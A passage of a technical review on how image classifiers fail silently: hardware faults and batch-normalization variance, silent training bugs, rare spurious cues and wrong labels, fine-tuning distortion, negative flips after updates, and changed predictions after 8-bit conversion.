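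| Outcome | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What carries the fault forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowDegrade | Falls over 10–100 steps, then stays low | Low | Gradient averages in the optimizer |
| SharpSlowDegrade | Drops at once, then behaves as in SlowDegrade | Low | Gradient averages in the optimizer |
| SharpDegrade | Drops at once and stays low | Low | Very large weights, which inflate the stored variance |
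| LowTestAccuracy | Normal | Falls | Stored variance in batch normalization |

The damage lasts only if something carries the error from one training step to the next. A wrong activation disappears with its batch, and later steps usually correct a slightly wrong weight. But many optimizers (the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes) keep running averages. Adam, which He used for all but one of the networks, stores an average $m$ of each weight's recent gradients and an average $v$ of their squares. It changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. One enormous gradient inflates both averages. With the usual settings, $m$ fades faster than $v$, and the large $\sqrt{v}$ then keeps the weight almost still, whatever the new gradients are.

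### Normal training accuracy, poor test accuracy

LowTestAccuracy is the one outcome of the four that leaves training accuracy untouched. It comes from batch normalization's stored variance, which follows the same rule as the stored mean. With $v_t$ now the stored variance at step $t$, $s_t^2$ the variance of the current batch and $\lambda$ the decay factor,

$$v_{t+1} = \lambda\, v_t + (1-\lambda)\, s_t^2$$

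Suppose a fault changes one value in a layer to $10^{13}$, while the same filter produces a million ordinary values for the rest of the batch. The variance of that batch is then about $(10^{13})^2 / 10^6 = 10^{20}$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, one hundredth of this enters the stored variance, which becomes $10^{18}$. This figure is realistic, since He found stored variances between $7.3 \times 10^{17}$ and $7.1 \times 10^{37}$ in the runs with this outcome.

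Training continues almost as before, because the network normalizes each new batch with that batch's own variance. During inference, however, it divides by the square root of the stored variance, here $10^9$. Every value in the filter's activation map shrinks to nearly zero, so the map is almost the same for every image and gives later layers almost no information about the image.

The stored variance does recover, since each normal batch multiplies the excess by $\lambda$. The number of steps $n$ that a value of $10^{18}$ needs to return to order 1 follows from $\lambda^n = 10^{-18}$:

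$$n = \frac{18}{-\log_{10}\lambda}$$

This gives about 390 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 4,100 for $\lambda = 0.99$. A full ResNet run in these experiments had only 1,960 steps. With a decay factor of 0.99, even a fault at the first step would have left a stored variance of about $3 \times 10^9$ at the end.

He observed LowTestAccuracy only in the ResNet version with a decay factor of 0.99. The other networks with batch normalization used 0.9. But by the same arithmetic, a fault in the last few hundred steps of a run at 0.9 should also leave the network damaged if training stops on schedule.

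An ordinary test would show that something is wrong with such a network, but not what. Good training accuracy with poor test accuracy is also the standard sign of memorization, so an engineer might reasonably blame the data or the size of the network and never suspect the chip. The weights may be fine, in which case recomputing the stored averages from ordinary images, as Wu and Johnson did, should repair most of the damage.

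### A cheap internal check

The faulty values are so extreme that a program can look for them directly. He's detector raises an alarm if one of the optimizer's gradient averages or one of the stored variances exceeds its upper bound.

The bound on the gradients starts at the classification layer. With softmax and the usual loss, the gradient for class score $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)/m$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is now the batch size. Since $p_k$ and $y_k$ both lie between 0 and 1, this gradient lies between $-1/m$ and $1/m$. The derivation then assumes that values keep about the same variance from layer to layer and that the gradients follow a bell curve. If a weight's gradient is a sum of $n_l$ terms, its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{n_l}/m$. The detector allows twenty standard deviations:

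$$|g| \le \frac{20\sqrt{n_l}}{m}$$

Under these assumptions, the chance that a healthy gradient exceeds the bound is below $10^{-88}$. Real gradients do not follow a bell curve that exactly, but the bound leaves plenty of room for error. The bound on the stored variance, 3.2 million for the ResNet, also leaves plenty of room. The smallest stored variance in any LowTestAccuracy run was more than a hundred billion times larger than that bound.

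The detector takes 24 to 32 lines of code, including recovery code, and slows training by 0.003–0.025%. The extreme values always appear within two steps of the fault, so the program can respond to an alarm by repeating the last two steps. A more general method, which adds checksums to the layers' calculations, slowed training by 5–7% in the same study.

The detector uses no test images, which is evidence against the claim that only large-scale measurement reveals the damage. At least for this fault, it also doesn't need to run during training. In the example above, the finished network has a stored variance of $3 \times 10^9$ against a bound of $3.2 \times 10^6$, and anyone with access to the file could read that value.

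Most faults cause only small errors, which leave the detector nothing to find. Runs with these faults were fine when judged by their loss and accuracy. But Summers and Dinneen found that changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount altered about a tenth of a network's predictions on CIFAR-10. An early hardware fault probably has a similar effect. The resulting network would differ from the one a fault-free run would have produced, but no more than a network trained from another seed would.

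### Faulty chips in real data centres

Real hardware faults often come from a defect in the silicon, so the same chip can go wrong repeatedly rather than producing a single random bit flip. Meta reported in July 2025 that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand in its data centres, compared with about one in a million for the random flips that engineers used to worry about. Most of the detailed evidence on how these faults affect training comes from language models.

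In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained the same language model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They made every computation reproducible, so that only the hardware could cause a difference. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, but then its weights also began to drift quickly.

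Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model on multiple-choice questions. On one question set, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.79%. Repeating the run there with a different seed changed 6.7% of the answers. Fine-tuning on most of the faulty machines changed between 4.5% and 6.2%, and on several it changed none. On one other faulty machine, the loss shot up near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model had an accuracy of zero. The same machine produced normal models on two other question sets.

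A disagreement test would therefore have found the one ruined model, as would any other test, and passed the rest as normal. That is hard to call a failure of the test, because if a corrupted run differs from a clean one no more than two clean runs differ from each other, there may be no damage to detect in the model, even if the machine that trained it is faulty.

A defective machine still has to be found, because its next error may be worse. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from the data centres of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. The errors depended on the operation and the size of the numbers, and one processor's results were typically off by less than a thousandth. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal. About 40% of the faults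 first appeared around a year after the hardware went into service, so testing a processor on arrival is not enough.

The training loss was not much help either. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. They resolved 40 incidents by replaying the same training steps on different hardware and comparing the intermediate numbers bit by bit. Like He's detector, this method checks values inside the computation, but it requires a saved copy of the model from before the error and software that gives exactly the same result every time.

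These studies also raise doubts about how far the simulated results carry over. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a modern data-centre graphics processor and collected 600 million wrong values:

| Kind of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Ordinary-looking but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Infinite or undefined | 1.01% |

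A common safeguard, checking only for infinite or undefined numbers, would miss 99% of these values. The bits that set a number's order of magnitude were also the least likely to flip. In He's experiments, flips in the top two of those bits caused 32–44% of all unexpected outcomes. If real defects seldom affect these bits, the 9.7–17.7% figure may be too high for a modern processor, and a larger share of the errors may be too small for bounds to catch. Zheng and colleagues consider monitoring numerical ranges ineffective for training large language models.

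The mechanism behind LowTestAccuracy is well established for image classifiers with batch normalization, but we don't know how often it occurs on real hardware. It could not have appeared in the studies at Amazon and ByteDance, because they covered large language models, which generally use normalization that stores no running averages.

### Bugs that let training finish

Mistakes in the training program probably cause trouble more often than faulty chips do. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) note in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that most bugs in such programs do not crash them. The program runs to the end and produces a network that is worse than it should be, but nobody knows in advance how good it should be.

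Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors with known causes from bug reports, forums and industrial accounts. Engineers' own code was responsible for 32% and the training software for another 32%. Hardware accounted for 12%. (The collection includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed and explained, so the real proportions could be different.)

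Two of the mistakes are easy to make with an image classifier. One is forgetting to clear the gradients between training steps. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones unless the program clears them first, so every step then follows a mixture of current and outdated gradients. The other mistake is setting up the optimizer before replacing the network's classification layer to adapt it to new classes. The optimizer then holds the weights of the discarded layer and never updates the new one, which keeps its random starting weights. The loss may still go down because the earlier layers can partly adapt to the new layer.

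In a third case, from a PyTorch forum, a program enlarged its training images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of resizing them to 224 × 224. The main symptom was slow training. Loss and accuracy changed much as they do in a normal run.

The same paper presents TrainCheck, a tool that looks for such errors during training. It records correct training programs as they run, derives rules that always hold in them, and checks whether a new run satisfies them. One rule might be that two processors with copies of the same layer must always hold identical weights. A violation of that rule went unnoticed for ten days during the training of BLOOM, a large language model, because loss and accuracy both looked normal.

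TrainCheck found 18 of 20 real errors within a single training step, while existing methods found two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). The tool checks only for incorrect operations, so it would not flag a badly chosen learning rate.

Some bugs can be detected before training starts. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes 18 quick checks that need only an untrained network and one batch of images. One check replaces the first image in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the class scores of all the other images stay exactly the same. The scores changed in a popular library's version of the GCViT transformer, so the network's answer for a photograph could depend on which other photographs were processed with it. A test score cannot reveal this bug, because the program still gives each image one answer and counts it as right or wrong.

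The checks caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 networks of unfamiliar designs. But only 3 of 28 real bugs from a programming forum, and 3 of 18 real errors from TrainCheck's public collection, were of a kind that a check before training could find. Planted bugs are a poor guide to how well checks work on real ones, because the person who plants them tends to choose kinds that a tool could in principle detect.

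### One to three odd images

A few odd training images can make a network untrustworthy even when the computer and the program work perfectly. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe an earlier face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to anyone in front of a pink background.

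To find out how few images this takes, Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class, such as the zeros in MNIST, and kept the labels correct. The pattern was either a small mark or faint or strong noise covering the whole image. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, each have 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

They then measured how strongly the finished network associated the pattern with the class. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the marked class $c$ for test image $x$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which the pattern raises this probability by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

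$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_c(\tilde{x}_i) - f_c(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for all three collections. If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" for a picture of a seven from 2% to 15%, that picture counts toward the score. The network may still answer "seven", so the score measures an association with the pattern and is a poor measure of how many answers change.

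Marking three training images with the strongest noise pattern, rather than none, significantly raised the spurious score in all six combinations of dataset and class. In some cases, one marked image was enough. Small marks had a weaker effect than noise across the whole image. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned the pattern even though the training program randomly shifted the images, which varied the pattern's position.

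This barely showed in accuracy on unmarked test images. The figures below cover every network in the experiment, from those trained on no marked images to those trained on thousands.

| Collection | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.9% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Fashion-MNIST has the widest range, and its standard deviation, 1.0 point, is much larger than the other two. Still, an engineer could not have told from one of these scores whether the training set contained marked images.

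Strong noise makes any picture harder to recognize, so accuracy on marked test images was already lower with no marked training images. It began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. One to three can therefore create a measurable association without causing many additional mistakes.

A simplified case helps explain how a network can learn a pattern that appears in only one of 60,000 training images. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, trained on images in which one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every image but one. The gradient for that pixel's weight is the average, over all the images, of the error multiplied by the pixel's value. This product is zero for 59,999 images, so only the marked image changes the weight, and no other image reverses the change. Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model of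 this kind and found that the association between the pattern and the label jumps as soon as the share of marked images rises above zero, if the pattern is strong compared with the normal variation in the same part of the picture.

Inspecting the weights can work in such a simple setting. Yang and colleagues plotted the largest weight attached to each pixel in a small network without convolutions, and the marked corner stood out more as the number of marked images grew. But the corners of MNIST images are normally blank, which makes an unexpected weight there easy to notice. Photographs have no such blank area, and a convolutional filter slides over the whole picture, so its weights do not belong to any one corner.

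### Natural cues and possible remedies

Artificial marks might be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary backgrounds. They used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs with labels for both the object (60 classes) and the setting, such as autumn, grass or water. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a setting and remove every training photograph that has it.
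2. Put back a few photographs of one class in that setting, such as aeroplanes in autumn.
3. Train a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.
4. Test it on photographs of other objects in that setting and count how many it calls "aeroplane".

Ten photographs among tens of thousands were enough to raise the count significantly in five of the nine trials, so the problem is not limited to artificial patterns. However, the design made the problem easier to produce because autumn appeared only with aeroplanes. In most real collections, a common background would also appear with other classes, which would weaken the association. Something unusual that appears only a few times, like the pink background, is probably the greater danger.

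Two remedies helped. Adding random noise to the training images makes every part of the picture vary, so a weight that responds to the pattern also responds to noise in thousands of other images and causes errors there. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and when a weight depends on only a few images, they do little to counteract that pull. At suitable strengths, both methods lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked images with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed the association completely.

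Limiting the size of the gradients reduced the association only when it also reduced accuracy. Two methods meant to remove the influence of particular images after training were ineffective. The usual treatments for spurious cues, such as balancing the number of images with and without the cue, require an engineer to know what the cue is. Computing the spurious score does too, because it involves adding the cue to test images. If someone plants the cue deliberately, it is a backdoor, and that person has every reason to choose one that nobody will think to test.

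### Wrong labels

A training image can also look perfectly normal and have the wrong label. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated. Imagine a group of huskies that the network cannot tell apart, and suppose that labellers called a share $q$ of them "wolf" by mistake. If the network gives "husky" the probability $p$ and "wolf" the rest, its average loss on the group is

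$$L(p) = -(1-q)\log p - q\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 1-q$. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network does best to say "husky" with 95% probability, and its answer is still correct. It is less confident, but accuracy takes no account of that. Only when more than half the labels in the group are wrong does the answer change to "wolf". (A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels, which may affect its answers for similar pictures.)

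Labelling mistakes concentrated in one group of images can outnumber the correct labels in that group, which scattered mistakes seldom do. Suppose labellers mistook 60% of the huskies photographed in snow for wolves and made no other mistakes. A network trained on these labels will tend to call every husky in snow a wolf. If the same labellers also labelled the test set, it will contain the same mistakes, and the network's wrong answers will be scored as correct wherever they match those labels.

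Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 40 of which show huskies in snow, and 24 of those 40 are mislabelled "wolf". A network that calls all 40 wolves gets 24 marked as right, while one that correctly calls them all huskies gets 16, so the worse network scores 0.08 percentage points higher. That gap is more than twice the real standard deviation of 0.033 points that Jordan found between normal runs on CIFAR-10. Adding more test images labelled by the same people would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Correcting the 24 wrong labels would give the better network 40 right answers and the other none.

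## What do fine-tuning and other changes after deployment alter?

Engineers rarely leave a classifier as it was when they first tested it. They fine-tune it on new images, add classes, compress it to fit on a phone or move it to another kind of chip, and some systems adjust themselves to the images they receive. Any of these changes can alter how the classifier labels images unrelated to the reason for the change.

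### Why new images change old answers

The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is $s = w \cdot x$. Suppose it takes one training step on a new image $x_{\text{new}}$, and let $e$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the score. The step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, e\, x_{\text{new}}$, so the score of an old image changes too:

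$$\Delta s(x_{\text{old}}) = -\eta\, e\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

The product in parentheses measures how much the two images overlap in their features. The old image's score stays the same only if the product is zero. In a convolutional network some overlap is almost certain, because every filter slides over every image. For example, a filter that matches fur helps recognize cats, dogs and bears. If engineers fine-tune the network to tell dog breeds apart, training may change that filter, which will also change the scores for bears.

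The original training data included bears. If a training step on dogs had damaged the scores for bears, the loss would have risen on the next batch with bears, and the gradient would have pushed the weights back. When the new data contain only dogs, the loss has no term for bears, so training doesn't correct the damage. Similarly, if all the new images are photographs, the loss doesn't correct a drop in the network's accuracy on sketches of any class.

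### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, give the usual measure. (Their classifiers sort phone apps, but the definition applies to images as well.) Let $A_j^o$ be the accuracy on data collection $j$ after update $o$. Forgetting after update $k$ is the fall from the best earlier accuracy:

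$$F_j^k = \max_{o<k} A_j^o - A_j^k$$

If a network scores 90% on animal photographs after its first round of training, 92% after the second and 85% after the third, its forgetting is seven percentage points, the drop from its best score.

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored or artificially generated old examples into the new training data. If storing old data is impractical or raises privacy concerns, engineers can instead penalize changes to important weights:

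$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i \Omega_i \left(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $\Omega_i$ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation is a well-known example. Other methods reserve separate weights for each task.

Replay can only protect behaviour that the stored images exercise. A store of ordinary photographs would do little for sketches.

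### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can do harm even if the network already has all the features it needs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Both give the network a new classification layer, but linear probing trains only that layer, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

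Their explanation uses a network with two linear layers, which is small enough to work through by hand. Take an input with two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the network compute

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

The weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained features and $v$ is the new last layer. Suppose the correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining produced $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. These features are perfect, since $v = 2$ would make the network right for every input. But $x_2$ is zero in all the new training data.

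Linear probing changes only $v$. Fitting the training data requires $v b_1 = 2$, which gives $v = 2$. The model is then correct on all inputs, including those outside the training data.

Full fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. It leaves $b_2$ at 1 because the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in all the training data. With very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$, so $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The network is now right on all the training data, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it gives $v b_2 \approx 1.25$ instead of the correct 2.

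Stopping earlier would not help, because the answer for $(0, 1)$ is right only when $v$ reaches 2. By then $b_1$ would be $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the answer for $(1, 0)$ would be 4.47. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. At every moment of fine-tuning, the error outside the range of the training data stays above a lower bound. The bound is higher when the last layer starts further from its ideal value, and it can vanish if the pretrained features are poor.

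The explanation also suggests training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network as a remedy. In the example, $v$ would already be 2 when fine-tuning starts, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would not change $b_1$.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on real networks, mostly ResNet-50s. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of images like those used in training and ten sets that differed from them.

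| Method | Same kind of image | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

An engineer who used an ordinary test set to compare full fine-tuning with training only the last layer would choose full fine-tuning because it scores two points higher, and would not notice that it scores seven points lower on shifted images.

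The size of the loss depends heavily on the images. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the average gap. On DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and then classified photographs, paintings and clip art, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the last layer scored 79.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the original CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%.

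The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the worked example, features that the training data do not use stay exactly the same. In a real ResNet-50 that learned to classify 17 kinds of animal, the features of shifted images moved by 0.0167 on average and those of ordinary images by 0.0188. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The success of the remedy that the theory suggests is better evidence. Training the last layer first reduced the movement to about 0.001, and accuracy on shifted images rose.

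### When full fine-tuning helps

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured what a working classifier loses when engineers fine-tune it. Kumar and colleagues' results do not show this, because they compared ways of learning a new task. Yuan and colleagues used CLIP, a family of networks that learn from pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each picture with the names of the classes, so its accuracy can be measured before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on ImageNet and averaged their accuracy over shifted collections such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

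| CLIP version | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Shifted, before | Shifted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 68.3% | 81.3% | 59.4% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 59.8% | 76.2% | 43.6% | 41.6% |

All three gained at least 12 points on ImageNet and lost accuracy on shifted images. The convolutional network lost the least, two points.

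When fine-tuning limited how far the weights could move, the ResNet-50's accuracy on shifted images was 42.4%, still below the starting value, and its ImageNet accuracy reached only 64.4%. Yuan and colleagues found that penalizing changes in the network's outputs on artificially altered training images worked better. They added a second penalty for when altering an image changed the output, and the network reached 76.9% on ImageNet and 46.3% on shifted images.

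Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The CLIP ResNet-50 correctly classified 10.3% of the images from unfamiliar camera locations before fine-tuning and 58.1% afterwards. Its initial accuracy was so low that it had little to lose, and it learned a good deal about wildlife photographs in general from the new images.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) contradicts Kumar and colleagues more directly, because both studies used DomainNet. Li and colleagues compared seven methods of fine-tuning a vision transformer, training it on one of DomainNet's six styles at a time and testing it on the others. Full fine-tuning was the most robust, with an average score of 73%, and training only the last layer was the least robust, with 61%.

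The most likely explanation is the pretraining. Li and colleagues' network had learned from ImageNet-21k, which is mostly photographs, while most of DomainNet's styles are drawings or graphics. If the pretrained features do not suit drawings, training only the last layer cannot improve them, but full fine-tuning can. This is compatible with the theory of feature distortion, which assumes that the pretrained features already suit both the new images and the shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues themselves found that full fine-tuning could do better than last-layer training on shifted images when they used an older pretraining method with weaker features.

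Kumar and colleagues also used less data, a reduced version of DomainNet with about 20,000 training images, while Li and colleagues used the full collection of 586,575. Li and colleagues report the highest robustness that each network reached during training, while Kumar and colleagues used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop. This third difference probably matters less, because full fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% compared with 67.1%, when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on shifted images. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

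Fine-tuning also changes how well a network withstands deliberate attack. Li and colleagues changed each pixel value in the test images by at most 1/255, choosing the changes to cause mistakes. On Caltech-256 (photographs in 256 classes), several fine-tuning methods reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the altered images peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. An engineer who tracked only accuracy on unaltered images would have kept training well past the most robust point.

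### Average accuracy and individual answers

Forgetting is a fall in average accuracy, so it misses most changes in individual answers. Ghiani and colleagues show that, for a single update, forgetting equals $\text{NFR} - \text{PFR}$, the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, if the previous version was the best so far. They use "regression" to mean only the negative flips. In their malware detectors, regression affected up to 3–6% of malware samples after an update, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

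The same calculation applies to the image classifiers of Ricci and colleagues, who trained an old network, always a ResNet-18, on half the classes in a dataset and a new network on all of them. They reported the error rates and negative flips below for images of the original classes, and the positive flips follow from the formula.

| Collection and new network | Old error | New error | Forgetting (points) | Negative flips | Positive flips |
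|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 33.27% | 40.40% | 7.13 | 14.04% | 6.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 33.27% | 37.26% | 3.99 | 12.20% | 8.21% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 25.55% | 28.40% | 2.85 | 9.15% | 6.30% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.55% | 22.32% | −3.23 | 6.14% | 9.37% |

With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, forgetting (the drop in average accuracy) is less than three points. This small drop hides negative flips on more than 9% of images, which the model classified correctly before the change but gets wrong afterward. With a ResNet-50, forgetting is negative because average accuracy improved.

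Some of these flips would have happened anyway, since even a new seed produces them. To allow for the error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the value it would have if the two networks' mistakes were independent:

$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1 - E_{\text{old}})\,E_{\text{new}}}$$

$E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the two error rates. The result is 30% for Yan and colleagues' two ImageNet networks, which differed only in training run. It is 43% on ImageNet and 52% on CIFAR-100 for Ricci and colleagues' ResNet-18s, so adding classes seems to disturb old answers more than retraining does.

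Missing data cannot be the reason, because Ricci and colleagues trained each new network from scratch on the old images as well as the new ones. They point instead to the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. A network that knows cats but not dogs can be right about a slightly dog-like cat with little effort. Once "dog" is one of the labels, the same picture has a strong competitor. Even if the scores for all the old classes stayed exactly the same, some images would flip because a new class scored higher. (For a few ambiguous pictures that may be unavoidable.)

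Retraining can make a classifier fail on images it used to get right, even when its earlier layers are frozen. Ricci and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, first on half the CIFAR-100 classes and then on all of them. The negative flip rate, which is the share of images that the model classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it, was still 7.08%.

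### Reducing negative flips

Greater accuracy does not by itself eliminate negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that about 3% of ImageNet images flipped from right to wrong even when the much more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, one of the earliest deep convolutional networks. They also gave extra weight in training to images the old network got right. This lowered the negative flip rate only slightly on ImageNet, from 6.44% to 5.72%, but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

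Their better method, focal distillation, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's scores, with most emphasis on images that the old network classified correctly. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i\right]\right)\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| s_{\text{new}}(x_i) - s_{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the list of class scores for image $i$. The constant $\alpha$ applies to every image, and $\beta$ applies only to images the old network classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell to 2.35% on ImageNet and 2.71% on iNaturalist, while the new networks' error rates rose by less than one percentage point.

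Averaging the scores of many networks lowers the negative flip rate even further. When Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new ImageNet networks with an ensemble each, the rate was 1.70%, but each ensemble had about 16 times as many weights as a single network.

*ELODI* explains why averaging helps. For a given image, the scores from differently seeded copies of one design scatter around a mean with covariance $\Sigma$. The average of $m$ copies has the same mean but a covariance of only $\Sigma/m$, so the difference between two ensembles of the same design shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. With eight copies in each ensemble, the difference is about 35% of that between two single networks. If the designs differ, so do the means, and the number of flips levels off above zero as copies are added. A test with 256 ResNet-18s on ImageNet agreed well with this account.

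The averaging mostly removes flips on images that were far from the boundary between two classes but whose scores varied a lot between copies of the network. The ELODI method avoids running many networks after deployment by training one network to match the ensemble's highest scores and deploying only that network.

These methods are less effective when an update adds classes, as Ricci and colleagues found when they compared them with their own.

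| Method | Negative flips, CIFAR-100 | Negative flips, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.04% | 9.15% |
| Focal distillation | 12.12% | 7.55% |
| ELODI | 10.56% | 7.61% |
| Ricci and colleagues | 9.26% | 6.09% |

Focal distillation, which trains a new network to match the old one's outputs, removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips (images the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) between Yan and colleagues' two ImageNet runs. It removed only about a sixth when the update added classes. One likely reason is that the old network has no scores for the new classes, so matching its outputs doesn't train the new network to score those classes low on images that belong to the old ones.

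Ricci and colleagues' method acts directly on that competition by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of all the new classes during training, 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 10 for "cat" and 9 for the new class "dog". With a bonus of 4, "dog" leads by 13 to 10, so the network has to learn a much wider gap to get the picture right. That gap remains when the bonus is removed after training. On its own, this makes the network worse at the new classes, so the method also distils from a second network that learned all the classes in the ordinary way. On both datasets, overall error was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

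All the methods that copy the old network assume that the way it reached its correct answers is worth preserving. If it reached some of them by relying on a spurious cue, a network trained to match its scores may learn to rely on that cue too.

### Lower precision and pruning

Compression changes a network without training it on new images. Most networks train with 32-bit numbers, which engineers often convert to 8-bit numbers so that the network runs faster and needs less memory. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If the activations in a layer run from 0 to 6, these values are about 0.024 apart, and rounding can shift an activation by up to about 0.012.

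The conversion program usually sets these ranges by running a few hundred calibration images through the network. If it uses the largest activation as the limit, a single calibration image with an activation of 60 makes the steps ten times as coarse for every later image.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted public networks with four widely used programs and compared their answers with those of the originals on 7,854 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. On MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two small networks designed for phones, 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 84 percentage points, which any test would catch. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original in the four other conversions below. DeiT is a vision transformer.

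| Network and conversion program | Changed answers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |

Of the three ResNet-50 conversions, the one with the smallest change in accuracy changed the most predictions. It corrected 102 of the original network's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so it classified 12 fewer images correctly. It also replaced one wrong label with another in roughly 100 cases.

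Changing the calibration images altered the model's predictions almost as much as the conversion itself. Rane repeated the ONNX Runtime conversion with a different set of 256 images, and the two 8-bit versions of the ResNet-50 disagreed on 3.44% of photographs. Testing one converted model therefore does not cover another, even if both were made with the same program and settings.

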